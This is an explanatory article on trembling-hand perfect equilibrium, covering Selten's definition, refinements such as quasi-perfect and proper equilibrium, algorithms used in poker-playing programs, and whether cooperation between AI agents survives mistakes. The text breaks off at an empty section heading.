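# Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium and its uses in cooperative AI and logical counterfactuals

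## Selten's definition: equilibria that survive small mistakes

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that still holds when every player has a very small chance of doing something unintended. The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed the concept in 1975, and economists use it to discard predictions that rest on threats nobody would carry out. Computer scientists have since used it in game-playing programs and to study whether cooperation between AI agents holds up under error. Researchers who study agents that reason about their own source code use a related device. All of these uses address the same difficulty, which is that the question of what a player would do in a situation has no clear meaning unless the situation has some probability of arising.

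A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number representing how much the player values the result, and each player tries to maximize their expected payoff. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and it may leave some choices to chance, with stated probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. Many games have several, and some of these are implausible.

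### Threats that cost nothing

The trouble is easiest to see in an extensive-form game, a game written as a tree of successive moves that shows what each player knows at each move. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, already holds. If the first firm stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can either give way, so that the entrant gets 3 and the incumbent gets 1, or start a price war that leaves both with 0. The payoffs come from van Damme's survey *Strategic equilibrium* (2002), and the example follows one that Selten used in 1965.

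Entry followed by giving way is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a Nash equilibrium for the incumbent to plan a price war and the entrant to stay out. Entering would cut the entrant's payoff from 1 to 0, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning a war that never happens. Yet an incumbent who faced an entrant would give way, because giving way pays 1 and fighting pays 0. The Nash condition weighs each payoff by the probability that play leads to it, so it doesn't require plans to be optimal at points that play never reaches.

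Selten's first remedy, in 1965, was subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the game tree that starts at a single decision point and could be played as a separate game. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames the players never reach. The incumbent's choice after entry is a subgame, and a price war is not optimal there, so subgame perfection rules out the second equilibrium.

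Ten years later, Selten (1975) wrote in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* that this definition "does not remove all difficulties" and that he had used the word "perfect" prematurely. A three-player game from that paper, called Selten's horse after the shape of its tree, shows what was missing. Player 1 gives the move to either player 2 or player 3. If player 2 gets the move, they can end the game with a payoff of 1 for everybody or pass the move to player 3. If player 3 gets the move, they choose Left or Right without knowing who passed it to them. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are as follows.

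| How the move came to player 3 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from player 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| From player 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 gives the move to player 3, player 3 chooses Right, and player 2 plans to end the game if given the move. Player 1 gets 3 and would get only 1 by giving the move to player 2. Player 3 gets 2 and would otherwise get 0. Player 2 never moves, so the plan doesn't affect player 2's payoff. But the plan is as absurd as the price war, because if player 2 did get the move, ending the game would bring 1, while passing the move to player 3, who chooses Right, would bring 4. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out this equilibrium because the only subgame is the whole game. Player 3's two decision points form a single information set, meaning a group of points that the player to move cannot tell apart, and any smaller subgame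 would split that set.

### Perturbed games and their limit

Selten's second remedy was to make sure that play reaches every point of the tree with some probability. He gave every action in the original game a small positive minimum probability, so that no player could avoid any action completely. The result is called a perturbed game. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, each player does as well as the minimums allow. If the equilibria of successive perturbed games approach some set of strategies in the original game as all the minimums shrink to zero, that limit is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, or perfect equilibrium for short.

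A small game shows the whole procedure. Two players choose at the same time, player 1 between Up and Down and player 2 between Left and Right. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Up with Left is a Nash equilibrium, because either player's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if they switched alone. Down with Right is also a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 gets 2 from either action against Right, as does player 2 against Down. Both players are better off at Down with Right than at Up with Left.

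Now suppose that player 2 intends Right but slips to Left with probability e. Up earns player 1 1 with probability e and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 − e, while Down earns 0 with probability e and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 − 2e. Up is therefore better by e, however small e is. The game is symmetric, so player 2 likewise does better with Left than with Right whenever player 1 might slip to Up. In a perturbed game where every action has a minimum probability of e, the only equilibrium has player 1 choosing Up and player 2 choosing Left with the maximum probability, 1 − e. Each earns 1 + e² on average. As e goes to zero, the strategies converge to Up with Left and the payoffs to 1 each, so the equilibrium worth 2 to both players does not survive.

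That result surprises people who expect a refinement to pick the better outcome, because perfection tests only whether a choice is safe against small errors, and a safe choice can be good or bad. In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the concept with another two-by-two game, in which both players always receive the same payoff. Perfection removes an equilibrium built on weakly dominated actions and leaves the one they consider the only sensible equilibrium.

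The same reasoning rules out the bad equilibrium in Selten's horse. Once player 1 sometimes hands the move to player 2 by mistake, player 2's plan affects player 2's expected payoff. If player 3 chooses Right with probability 1 − e, player 2 expects 4(1 − e) from passing the move on, which is more than the 1 from ending the game whenever e is below three quarters.

A different equilibrium meets Selten's definition. In it, player 1 gives the move to player 2, player 2 ends the game, and player 3 would choose Left. Player 3 now moves only after somebody's mistake. If player 1 slips with probability a and player 2 with probability b, Left earns player 3 (1 − a)b and Right earns 2a, so Left is better if player 2's slips are a little more than twice as common as player 1's. Nothing in the game makes them that common, but the equilibrium still qualifies because, as van Damme points out, a perfect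 equilibrium has to withstand only one sequence of vanishing trembles, and we can choose a favourable one. John Harsanyi and Selten later studied a stricter version in which all mistakes are equally likely.

Every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium. For game trees, the theorem assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Every perturbed game has an equilibrium by the same kind of fixed-point theorem that proves Nash's result, and because the set of strategies is closed and bounded, some subsequence of those equilibria converges to a limit. Finding the limit can be much harder than proving that it exists. When there are infinitely many actions, even the definition is open to dispute. Van Damme describes a game in which two players each pick a number between 0 and ½ and the only equilibrium uses dominated strategies. *A general definition of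 perfect equilibrium* (2025) lists several rival extensions of the definition and adds one meant to be robust against all possible types of mistakes.

Every strict equilibrium of a finite game is perfect. In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. Expected payoffs change continuously with the probability of a tremble, so deviating still lowers a player's payoff when the trembles are small enough. Up with Left is strict. A player who deviates from it alone loses 1, and this loss falls only to 1 − e when the other player slips with probability e. Down with Right is not strict, because a player who deviates from it alone loses nothing. Strict equilibria involve no randomising, and many games have no strict equilibrium.

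In a two-player simultaneous game, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when it contains no weakly dominated strategies, so checking for perfection doesn't require limits. A strategy is weakly dominated if it is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, as Down is compared with Up. Trembles give positive probability to the cases where it is worse, so no perfect equilibrium contains such a strategy. Conversely, if a player's equilibrium strategy is not weakly dominated, it is a best reply to some opposing strategy that gives every action positive probability. It is also a best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so it is a best reply to any mixture of the two. Shrinking the weight on the first opposing strategy to zero gives the sequence that the definition requires. With three or more players, an equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies may not be perfect,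 because the beliefs that justify a strategy may have to correlate the opponents' actions, and Selten's trembles are independent.

### What the mistakes stand for

In van Damme's account of Selten's 1975 model, a player at any information set has a small probability ε of suffering "momentary insanity". A psychological mechanism, which Selten left unspecified, then picks the action, giving every action a positive chance. If the player means to take an action with probability s, and the mechanism picks it with probability σ, the player actually takes it with probability (1 − ε)s + εσ. The chance of a lapse does not depend on what the player intended, and lapses at different points of the game are independent. On this view, complete rationality is a limiting case of incomplete rationality. The model does not estimate how often real players err, since their error rates do not shrink to zero.

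Independence is a strong assumption, because a player who has watched an opponent blunder several times must still treat each blunder as an isolated accident and expect sensible play afterwards. Selten illustrated the odd consequences of such persistent rationality in 1978 with a chain store that faces the entry game in one town after another. In the last town the owner has no reason to fight and will give way whatever happened before. The same then holds in the second-to-last town, and so on back to the first. Yet most people expect the owner to fight early entrants to deter later ones, even after following the argument. Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance to how people behave.

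Philip Reny argued that once a player has made a plainly irrational move, the players can no longer all take one another's rationality for granted. Ken Binmore objected that people depart from rationality systematically, not through random lapses. Robert Aumann replied that common knowledge of rationality is coherent and implies reasoning backwards from the end of the game, at least where every player sees all earlier moves. The dispute bears directly on perfect equilibrium because every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect.

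### Fear of one's own slips

Selten placed the trembles at each information set instead of on whole plans. He treated a player as a team of agents, one for each information set, who have the same payoffs but decide separately. An agent who moves early therefore has to account for possible mistakes by later agents of the same player, which can matter even in a one-player game.

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives the example of a player who can take 1 now, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. If the player would choose 0 by mistake with probability q, continuing is worth 1 − q, while stopping is worth 1. Stopping is better for any positive q, so it is the only perfect equilibrium, although a player who makes no mistakes would get 1 either way.

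The caution does no harm in that example, but with a second player it can lead someone to choose a weakly dominated strategy. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, give a game tree in which player 1 either keeps a decision or hands it to player 2, and whoever decides chooses between 1 for both players and 0 for both. Keeping the decision and choosing 1 guarantees the best result, so it weakly dominates handing over. But if player 1 slips twice in a thousand decisions and player 2 once, handing over is worth 0.999 and keeping the decision 0.998. Handing over remains better as both error rates shrink toward zero in proportion, so it is part of a perfect equilibrium.

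Jean-François Mertens's *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (1995) gives a worse case, in which each player has a dominant strategy and yet the pair of dominant strategies is not perfect in the game tree. Two players vote secretly on which of them should do a simple task. Both get 1 if the task is done correctly and 0 if not. If the votes agree, the player they name does it. If each votes for the other, the task is done correctly without either of them. If each votes for himself, a coin toss decides. The player who gets the job does not learn whether the votes or the coin toss chose him. Each player's dominant strategy is to vote for himself and do the task correctly, which is never worse than any other plan.

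Now suppose that player 1 bungles the task with probability a and player 2 with probability b, and that player 2 votes for himself. If player 1 also votes for himself, a coin toss decides who does the task, and it succeeds with probability 1 − (a + b)/2. If he votes for player 2, it succeeds with probability 1 − b. Player 1 should therefore vote for himself only if a is smaller than b. By the same calculation, if player 1 votes for himself, player 2 should do so only if b is smaller than a. These conditions cannot both hold, so in every perfect equilibrium at least one player votes for the other. The players have to agree on which of them is more likely to bungle the task, and at least one gives up his dominant strategy of voting for himself, even as a and b approach zero.

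Mertens preferred quasi-perfect equilibrium, a variant that van Damme introduced in 1984, in which players allow for others' future mistakes but not their own. In the definition given by Pimienta and Shen (2010) in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, a player at an information set values each action by the best payoff he could still get after it if he made no further errors while the other players trembled. Any action worth less than another may have a probability of at most ε, and a quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero. In the vote, each player now compares 1 − b/2 with 1 − b, or the same with a, and votes for himself. Quasi-perfect equilibria never use weakly dominated strategies. Mertens called the concept "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself", and the voting game strongly supports him, since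 a solution that rules out dominant strategies is hard to defend.

Quasi-perfection has a drawback in the one-player tree. Because the player ignores the chance of slipping later, continuing is as good as stopping, and quasi-perfection allows both. Blume and Meier find this odd, because if mistakes are possible at all, a player has no reason to risk one when the best payoff is available immediately. Their own variant takes a player's future slips into account but makes them infinitely less likely than slips by others. The player then stops at once in the one-player tree and keeps the decision in the two-player one. No variant can satisfy both Selten's definition and van Damme's in every game, because in games like Mertens's vote the two have no equilibrium in common.

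Pimienta and Shen prove that, for any given game tree, perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs. The examples above all depend on exact ties. If continuing led to 1.01 instead of 1, the player would continue whenever the chance of a slip was below about 1 percent, and so would continue in the limit under either definition.

### Myerson's objection and proper equilibrium

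Roger Myerson raised a different complaint in 1978, that adding a strictly dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, can change which equilibria are perfect. Van Damme illustrates this with the following game, in which he leaves the bottom right payoff free and we set it to 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
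| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Without the last row, Out with Right is a Nash equilibrium, but Left weakly dominates Right, so only Top with Left is perfect. The last row adds Bottom, which no sensible player 1 would choose because Out and Top both do better against either column. When player 1 intends to play Out, player 2's choice matters only if player 1 slips. Left is better by 1 if the slip is to Top, and Right is better by 1 if it is to Bottom. The definition allows slips to Bottom to be more common than slips to Top, and Right is then the best reply. Adding a row that should be irrelevant therefore makes Out with Right perfect.

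Myerson addressed this by assuming that players are less likely to make mistakes that hurt them more. He called a set of strategies ε-proper if every action has positive probability and, whenever one action earns a player less than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero. In the game above, Bottom earns player 1 less than Top, so a slip to Bottom is at most ε times as likely as a slip to Top. Player 2 therefore goes back to Left, player 1 responds with Top for a payoff of 3, and Out with Right is ruled out again. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium of the payoff table is a perfect equilibrium of that table.

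Ranking mistakes by lost payoff also connects the table to the tree, because van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a game's payoff table leads to a quasi-perfect outcome in every tree with that table. It does not restore players' caution about their own later mistakes, as Ganzfried shows with the stop-or-continue tree. The player there has four complete plans, and only one of them, continuing and then choosing 0, earns less than 1. If that plan has weight ε², each of the two stopping plans has weight ε, and continuing and then choosing 1 has weight 1, then the worst mistake is ε times as likely as either stopping plan, which is all that properness requires. In the limit, as ε goes to 0, the player continues.

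## Computing these equilibria and using them in game-playing programs

Programs that play poker and similar games usually aim for a Nash equilibrium. Most of this work concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy earns at least a fixed amount on average, called the value of the game, against any opponent. It may still fail to profit from an opponent's mistake, because the Nash condition doesn't require the best play at points that only a mistake can lead to.

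Farina and Sandholm (2021) give a small example in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*. Black can end the game and win 1 from White, or pass the move to White, who then chooses to take either 0 or 5 from Black. Black should end the game, so White never moves, and a Nash equilibrium can include a plan for White to take 0. If Black passes by mistake, a program playing White with that plan takes 0 when it could have taken 5.

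Subgame perfection would correct this plan, but poker players hide their cards, so few points in the game tree start a subgame. Removing dominated strategies doesn't help much either, because almost any way of playing a hand can turn out well if the opponent blunders later. Still, a program can become very strong without any refinement. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018) point out in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* that the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with an approximate Nash equilibrium.

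### Linear programs with trembles

A linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and computers can solve very large ones. A game tree can be written in this form by listing every complete plan for each player, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the tree. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which already makes 64 plans. The standard remedy is to work with sequences instead. A sequence lists a player's own actions on the way to some point in the tree, and Kuhn poker has only 13 per player, including the empty one. Each sequence has a weight, the product of the probabilities that the player gives to its actions. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at every information set the weights of the possible continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that led there.

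The probability of any ending is the product of the two players' weights and the probability of the chance events, such as the deal. The expected payoff is therefore linear in one player's weights when the other's are fixed. Player 1 wants the weights that maximize the worst-case payoff. Finding the worst case for given weights is a linear program that minimizes the payoff, and linear programming duality turns it into a maximization with the same value. The two maximizations then combine into one linear program.

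Trembles are represented as lower bounds on the weights of sequences. For Selten's perfect equilibrium, a sequence extended by one action must have at least ε times the weight of the original sequence, so every action has a probability of at least ε. For quasi-perfect equilibrium, Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen showed in 2010 that it is enough to give every sequence of d actions a weight of at least ε^d.

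Farina and Sandholm show that requiring the same minimum weight ε for every sequence, though simpler, can fail. Suppose a player reaches an information set only through their own mistake and has two actions there. The player gives the mistake as little weight as possible, which is 2ε because each action needs at least ε. The two actions then get equal weight, even if one is strictly worse. The split stays equal as ε shrinks, so the limit may not even be subgame perfect. With a bound of ε on the mistake and ε² on each action after it, the worse action gets only ε² out of a total of ε, so its share vanishes as ε shrinks.

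### From a small epsilon to the exact limit

Solving the program for one tiny ε gives an equilibrium of one perturbed game, while a perfect equilibrium is a limit of such equilibria as ε shrinks to zero. Each solution comes from a basis, a selection of the program's variables that identifies one corner of the region the constraints allow, and a fixed basis gives the solution as a formula in ε. A basis that is optimal at one ε might not be optimal closer to zero. Farina and colleagues call a basis stable if it remains optimal for every smaller positive ε. In that case, the limit of the formula is an exact equilibrium.

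Every optimal basis is stable when ε is below some threshold, and earlier researchers had a formula for a value of ε guaranteed to be small enough. For a five-rank version of Leduc poker, a small game with two rounds of betting, that value is around 10^−5883. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't handle numbers this small, and using exact fractions makes the calculation extremely slow.

Farina and colleagues start with a much larger ε, such as 1/10, and test whether the resulting basis is stable, meaning that it stays optimal as ε approaches zero. A basis is optimal as long as certain expressions in ε are not negative. Suppose one of them is −ε + 50ε². It is positive at ε = 1/10 but negative whenever ε is below 1/50, so the basis is not stable. Near zero, each expression has the same sign as its first nonzero coefficient, here −1, so the test doesn't need to try smaller and smaller values. If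 the basis fails, the algorithm halves ε and solves the program again.

In their experiments, ε never had to go below one millionth. The algorithm found a quasi-perfect equilibrium of five-rank Leduc poker in 7 seconds, while the older formula took 28 minutes. In a nine-rank version with 32,724 possible endings, it found a quasi-perfect equilibrium in 52 seconds and a perfect equilibrium in 23 minutes. The older methods had not finished after six hours. Finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium of that game took 5 seconds.

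At points that play almost never reaches, an algorithm has to compute the ratio of two sequences' weights before it takes the limit. In the stop-or-continue tree, Ganzfried gives every action a probability of at least ε/(1 + ε). Continuing risks a slip, so the player continues with only that minimum probability, and then chooses 1 over 0 with the maximum probability, 1/(1 + ε). The sequence "continue" has weight ε/(1 + ε), and "continue, then choose 1" has weight ε/(1 + ε)². Both weights go to zero, so dividing one limit by the other would give 0/0. But their ratio is 1/(1 + ε), which tends to 1, so a player who continues by mistake should then choose 1.

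### Regret minimization with forced mistakes

Many strong poker programs use regret minimization instead of linear programming because it scales better to large games. The program plays against itself over many rounds. At each information set, it tracks each action's regret, the running total of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy the program used. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Counterfactual regret minimization, the standard version for game trees, weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to that information set. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

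*Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) lists only two earlier methods that compute perfect equilibria by repeatedly traversing the game tree, both from 2017. One of them adds trembles to regret minimization. If regret minimization recommends one of n actions with probability p, the program plays that action with probability ε + (1 − nε)p. With three actions and ε = 0.01, an action recommended with certainty is played 98 percent of the time. For a fixed ε, the method approaches an equilibrium of one perturbed game, but Farina and Sandholm warn that this equilibrium need not be close to a perfect equilibrium.

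Choosing ε is also awkward. A large value forces the program to keep making damaging mistakes, but with a small value it learns little about rare situations. If ε is 0.001, a point reached only after three mistakes comes up once in a billion games, so the regrets there barely change.

*Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lowers ε as it learns. The program measures the regret at each information set as if the opponent were certain to lead play there. When the largest of these regrets falls below a threshold, the program reduces both ε and the threshold. It also adds a penalty that keeps its strategy close to a reference strategy, which it updates at intervals. The penalty makes the latest strategy converge, so the program doesn't need to average its strategies over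 all rounds.

The experiments covered seven versions of four games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, the bidding game Goofspiel and Liar's Dice. These had from 12 to 34,952 information sets. With ε fixed at 0.1, the largest regret fell quickly, but exploitability stayed high. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy beyond the value of the game. With ε fixed at 0.001, the regret fell slowly, and in three-card Goofspiel it did not fall at all. A fixed value of 0.01 was the best compromise. The adaptive version, which ended at 0.001 or less in every game, did better than any fixed value. In the larger version of Liar's Dice, it brought the largest regret below 10^−10, with exploitability about as low as without trembles.

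The method still has to be tuned for each game. In Liar's Dice, the chosen setting turned the penalty off, which reduced the method to an existing form of regret minimization with adaptive trembles. The convergence proof also assumes unlimited rounds between updates of the reference strategy, but the experiments used 1 to 200.

### How hard the problem is in theory

For two-player zero-sum games, the main refinements can all be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game tree's size. Miltersen and Sørensen showed this for quasi-perfect equilibrium in 2010, and Farina and Gatti showed it for Selten's perfect equilibrium in 2017. In 2026 Ganzfried added extensive-form proper equilibrium, which applies Myerson's ranking of mistakes to the actions at each information set instead of to complete plans. ChatGPT produced a substantial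 part of Ganzfried's theorem and its proof.

Ganzfried's construction restricts the probabilities of the actions at each information set. With three actions, the probabilities must be proportional to 1, ε and ε² in some order, or be a mixture of such distributions. A player who maximizes their payoff under this restriction gives each worse action at most ε times the probability of a better one, as properness requires. Ten actions can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, but 100 variables are enough to describe all the mixtures, so the linear program stays manageable. The theorem does not make the method fast in practice, and Ganzfried leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

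Finding a perfect equilibrium is harder outside zero-sum games, but usually no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. With two players, both problems are complete for the class PPAD, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for the other. With three or more players, both are complete for the class FIXP, which consists of problems of finding fixed points of algebraic functions. The exact equilibrium probabilities may then be irrational, so a computer has to approximate them.

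An equilibrium with small trembles may be a poor approximation to a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) treats equilibria with small trembles as a technical step in Selten's definition rather than a natural approximation to its result. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even when three players always receive the same payoff, an equilibrium with trembles of 1/2^(2^n), where n grows with the size of the game, can lie a fixed distance from every perfect equilibrium.

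They also prove that checking a perfect equilibrium can be harder than finding one. If three players share the same payoffs and a table lists them all, picking the highest entry in the perturbed game's table gives a perfect equilibrium. But deciding whether given strategies form a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One favourable pattern of vanishing trembles makes an equilibrium perfect, but finding such a pattern can be very hard.

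Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, showed that finding a proper equilibrium of a game tree's payoff table is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, although the table may be exponentially larger than the tree. The question had been open since 2008. They also found the first natural class of games in which a refinement is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium. In polytope games, where each player chooses a point in a region defined by linear inequalities, finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players.

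### Re-solving part of a game during play

Games like full-scale poker are too large to solve in advance, so programs compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then work out a better strategy for the part they have reached. This second step, called subgame solving, was central to superhuman play in poker. Hidden information makes it difficult, because the cards an opponent is likely to hold depend on how the opponent has played so far. If the program assumes that the opponent followed the blueprint, its new strategy may be more exploitable than the old one.

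The usual safeguard is to solve a modified game, called a gadget game. In one version, the re-solving game, the opponent first learns their hidden information, then either enters the subgame or leaves with the payoff that a best response to the blueprint would have earned. No equilibrium strategy of this game is more exploitable than the blueprint. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that some of these equilibria are still much better than others.

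Their example modifies the game of Matching Pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 can forfeit and get −1, or guess and get 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Player 1 should never forfeit and should guess each side half the time, which earns ½ on average. The blueprint in this example forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads. The table compares the blueprint with three better strategies.

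| Player 1's strategy | Payoff against heads | Payoff against tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeit ½, heads ½ (blueprint) | 0 | −½ | 1 |
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Heads ¾, tails ¼ | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Heads ½, tails ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

In the re-solving game, player 2 can leave and hold player 1 to 0 after choosing heads, or to −½ after choosing tails. None of the four strategies, including the blueprint, gives player 2 a reason to enter, so all four are equilibrium strategies. As with the price war that never happens, player 1's choice has no effect on the payoff because player 2 never enters. In the full game, player 2 cannot leave, so the choice changes the payoff.

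Kubíček and colleagues therefore make the opponent enter with a small probability. If player 2 is equally likely to enter by mistake with heads or tails, any strategy that ever forfeits is no longer optimal. The other three strategies in the table remain optimal, so the trembles guarantee an exploitability of at most ½ in this game but do not select the best strategy. An alternative construction, the max-margin game, maximizes the smallest improvement over the blueprint. It selects heads with probability ¾, which improves player 1's payoff by ¾ against both heads and tails.

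The resulting concept, gadget game sequential equilibrium, is weaker than Selten's. It puts trembles only on the decisions that the gadget game adds, so it doesn't ensure sensible play after mistakes inside the subgame. But it is easier to compute, with small changes to the linear program or to regret minimization.

The experiments used a five-card version of Goofspiel, Leduc poker and a small version of Liar's Dice. For each game, the researchers generated 25 blueprints by stopping regret minimization at different stages, and 20 more at random. They compared solutions without trembles, with equally likely trembles, and with trembles proportional to how often the blueprint's opponent would reach each situation. Trembles did not increase exploitability and often reduced it, in some cases by more than 50 percent. The gains were larger in the re-solving game than in the max-margin game. In Leduc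 poker, re-solving with trembles beat max-margin, which researchers had long considered better.

Re-solving with trembles based on the blueprint performed about as well as the unsafe method, which assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint, and it kept the safety guarantee. It needed more rounds to converge, but when stopped early it did no worse than the version without trembles. It also performed consistently well in head-to-head matches in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, whereas the unsafe and max-margin methods each did well in one game and poorly in the other. Kubíček and colleagues have not yet tried the method in Texas hold'em.

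Trembles cannot fix every blueprint. If a blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, it scores 1 against scissors, and a safe replacement has to score at least as much against scissors. Only always playing rock does this, so it is the gadget game's only solution, even though an opponent who plays paper beats it every time.

### Which mistakes a program should prepare for

Selten's definition assumes that both players can tremble, but a program that reliably carries out its strategy doesn't need to guard against its own mistakes. In Farina and Sandholm's one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, only the opponent makes mistakes. This also simplifies the calculation, because ε now appears only in the expression that the linear program maximizes. The constraints stay the same as ε shrinks, so the solver can start from its previous solution.

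The calculation took 27 seconds for the first player in a version of Liar's Dice, compared with 2 minutes 18 seconds for ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium and 11 minutes for Selten's concept. Farina and Sandholm also solved a simplified endgame from Libratus's match, with 21.6 million possible endings, in 20 minutes for one player and 10 for the other. Numerical errors stopped the calculation of Selten's concept for both players and of ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium for one.

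Farina and Sandholm then played the refined strategies against imperfect opponents taken from successive stages of regret minimization. The refined strategies usually earned more than Nash strategies from two commercial solvers. In Liar's Dice, a solver's strategy sometimes did better, since an unrefined equilibrium can happen to work well against a particular opponent's errors. They call the comparison a "first smoke test" and do not treat it as evidence of an advantage against people.

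One-sided trembles are unsuitable outside zero-sum games because they can leave empty threats in place. If a program playing the entrant in the market-entry game never enters by mistake, the incumbent loses nothing by planning a price war, so the bad equilibrium in which the entrant stays out remains.

*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) further narrows the set of mistakes to consider. When an opponent makes a move that has zero probability in equilibrium, the program has evidence of that mistake but not of any others. Observable perfect equilibrium therefore gives a small minimum probability only to play consistent with the program's observations, and otherwise assumes that the opponent plays as well as possible. The program recalculates its strategy after each new observation.

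In a small poker game, both players put in 0.50. Player 1 has a winning or losing hand with equal probability and bets 0, 1 or 2, and player 2 then calls or folds. In equilibrium, player 1 bets 2 with every winning hand and two thirds of losing hands, and never bets 1. If player 1 does bet 1, player 2 can call with any probability from ½ to ⅔. Calling less often would make a bet of 1 profitable as a bluff, and calling more often would make it profitable with a winning hand. Perfect, quasi-perfect, one-sided quasi-perfect and extensive-form proper equilibrium all allow any probability in this range, because they don't specify whether player 1 is more likely to bet 1 by mistake with a winning or a losing hand.

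Observable perfect equilibrium selects the equilibrium in which player 2 calls with probability 5/9. If player 2 calls with probability c, the cost to player 1 of betting 1 instead of playing correctly is ⅔ − c with a winning hand and 2c − 1 with a losing one. If player 1 has to make this mistake but otherwise plays well, they make it with whichever hand costs less. Player 2 therefore maximizes the smaller cost by setting the two equal, which gives c = 5/9 and a cost of 1/9 with either hand.

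That choice protects player 2 against the version of the mistake that loses the least, but a real opponent may make one that loses more. If people who bet 1 nearly always held losing hands, player 2 would earn more by calling every time. Ganzfried therefore recommends using any information about how an opponent plays, and using refinements only when there is none.

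## Whether cooperation between AI agents survives mistakes

When two agents can both gain by working together, a mistake by either can harm both, whereas in a zero-sum game one player's mistake benefits the other. This matters for cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Selten's definition can't settle whether cooperation survives mistakes, because it uses error rates that shrink to zero, and a deployed agent's error rate doesn't shrink to zero.

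A game called the stag hunt shows the difference. If two hunters both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is a strict equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also a strict equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 0. Both equilibria are therefore perfect, so Selten's test does not rule out either.

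Suppose that a partner who intends to hunt stag fails to do so with a fixed probability e. Hunting stag then pays 4(1 − e) on average, which is more than 3 only if e is below 25 percent. If ten partners must all hunt stag, the average payoff is 4(1 − e)^10, and e must be below about 2.8 percent. An agent that errs once in 20 decisions is therefore reliable enough for a pair but not for the larger group. The two-by-two game from the first section has no such threshold, because a tremble of any size removes the better equilibrium.

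Researchers in cooperative AI seldom mention Selten's concept and usually write about noise or robustness instead. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It defines trembling-hand perfection for multi-agent influence diagrams, which represent a game as a graph of decisions, chance events and payoffs. *Decoding trust* (2023) also uses the phrase "trembling hands", but for a lasting error. Its agents learn a two-player trust game by trial and error, and keep trying random actions at a fixed rate after they have learned what works. Trust was lower when that rate was higher.

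### Tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift

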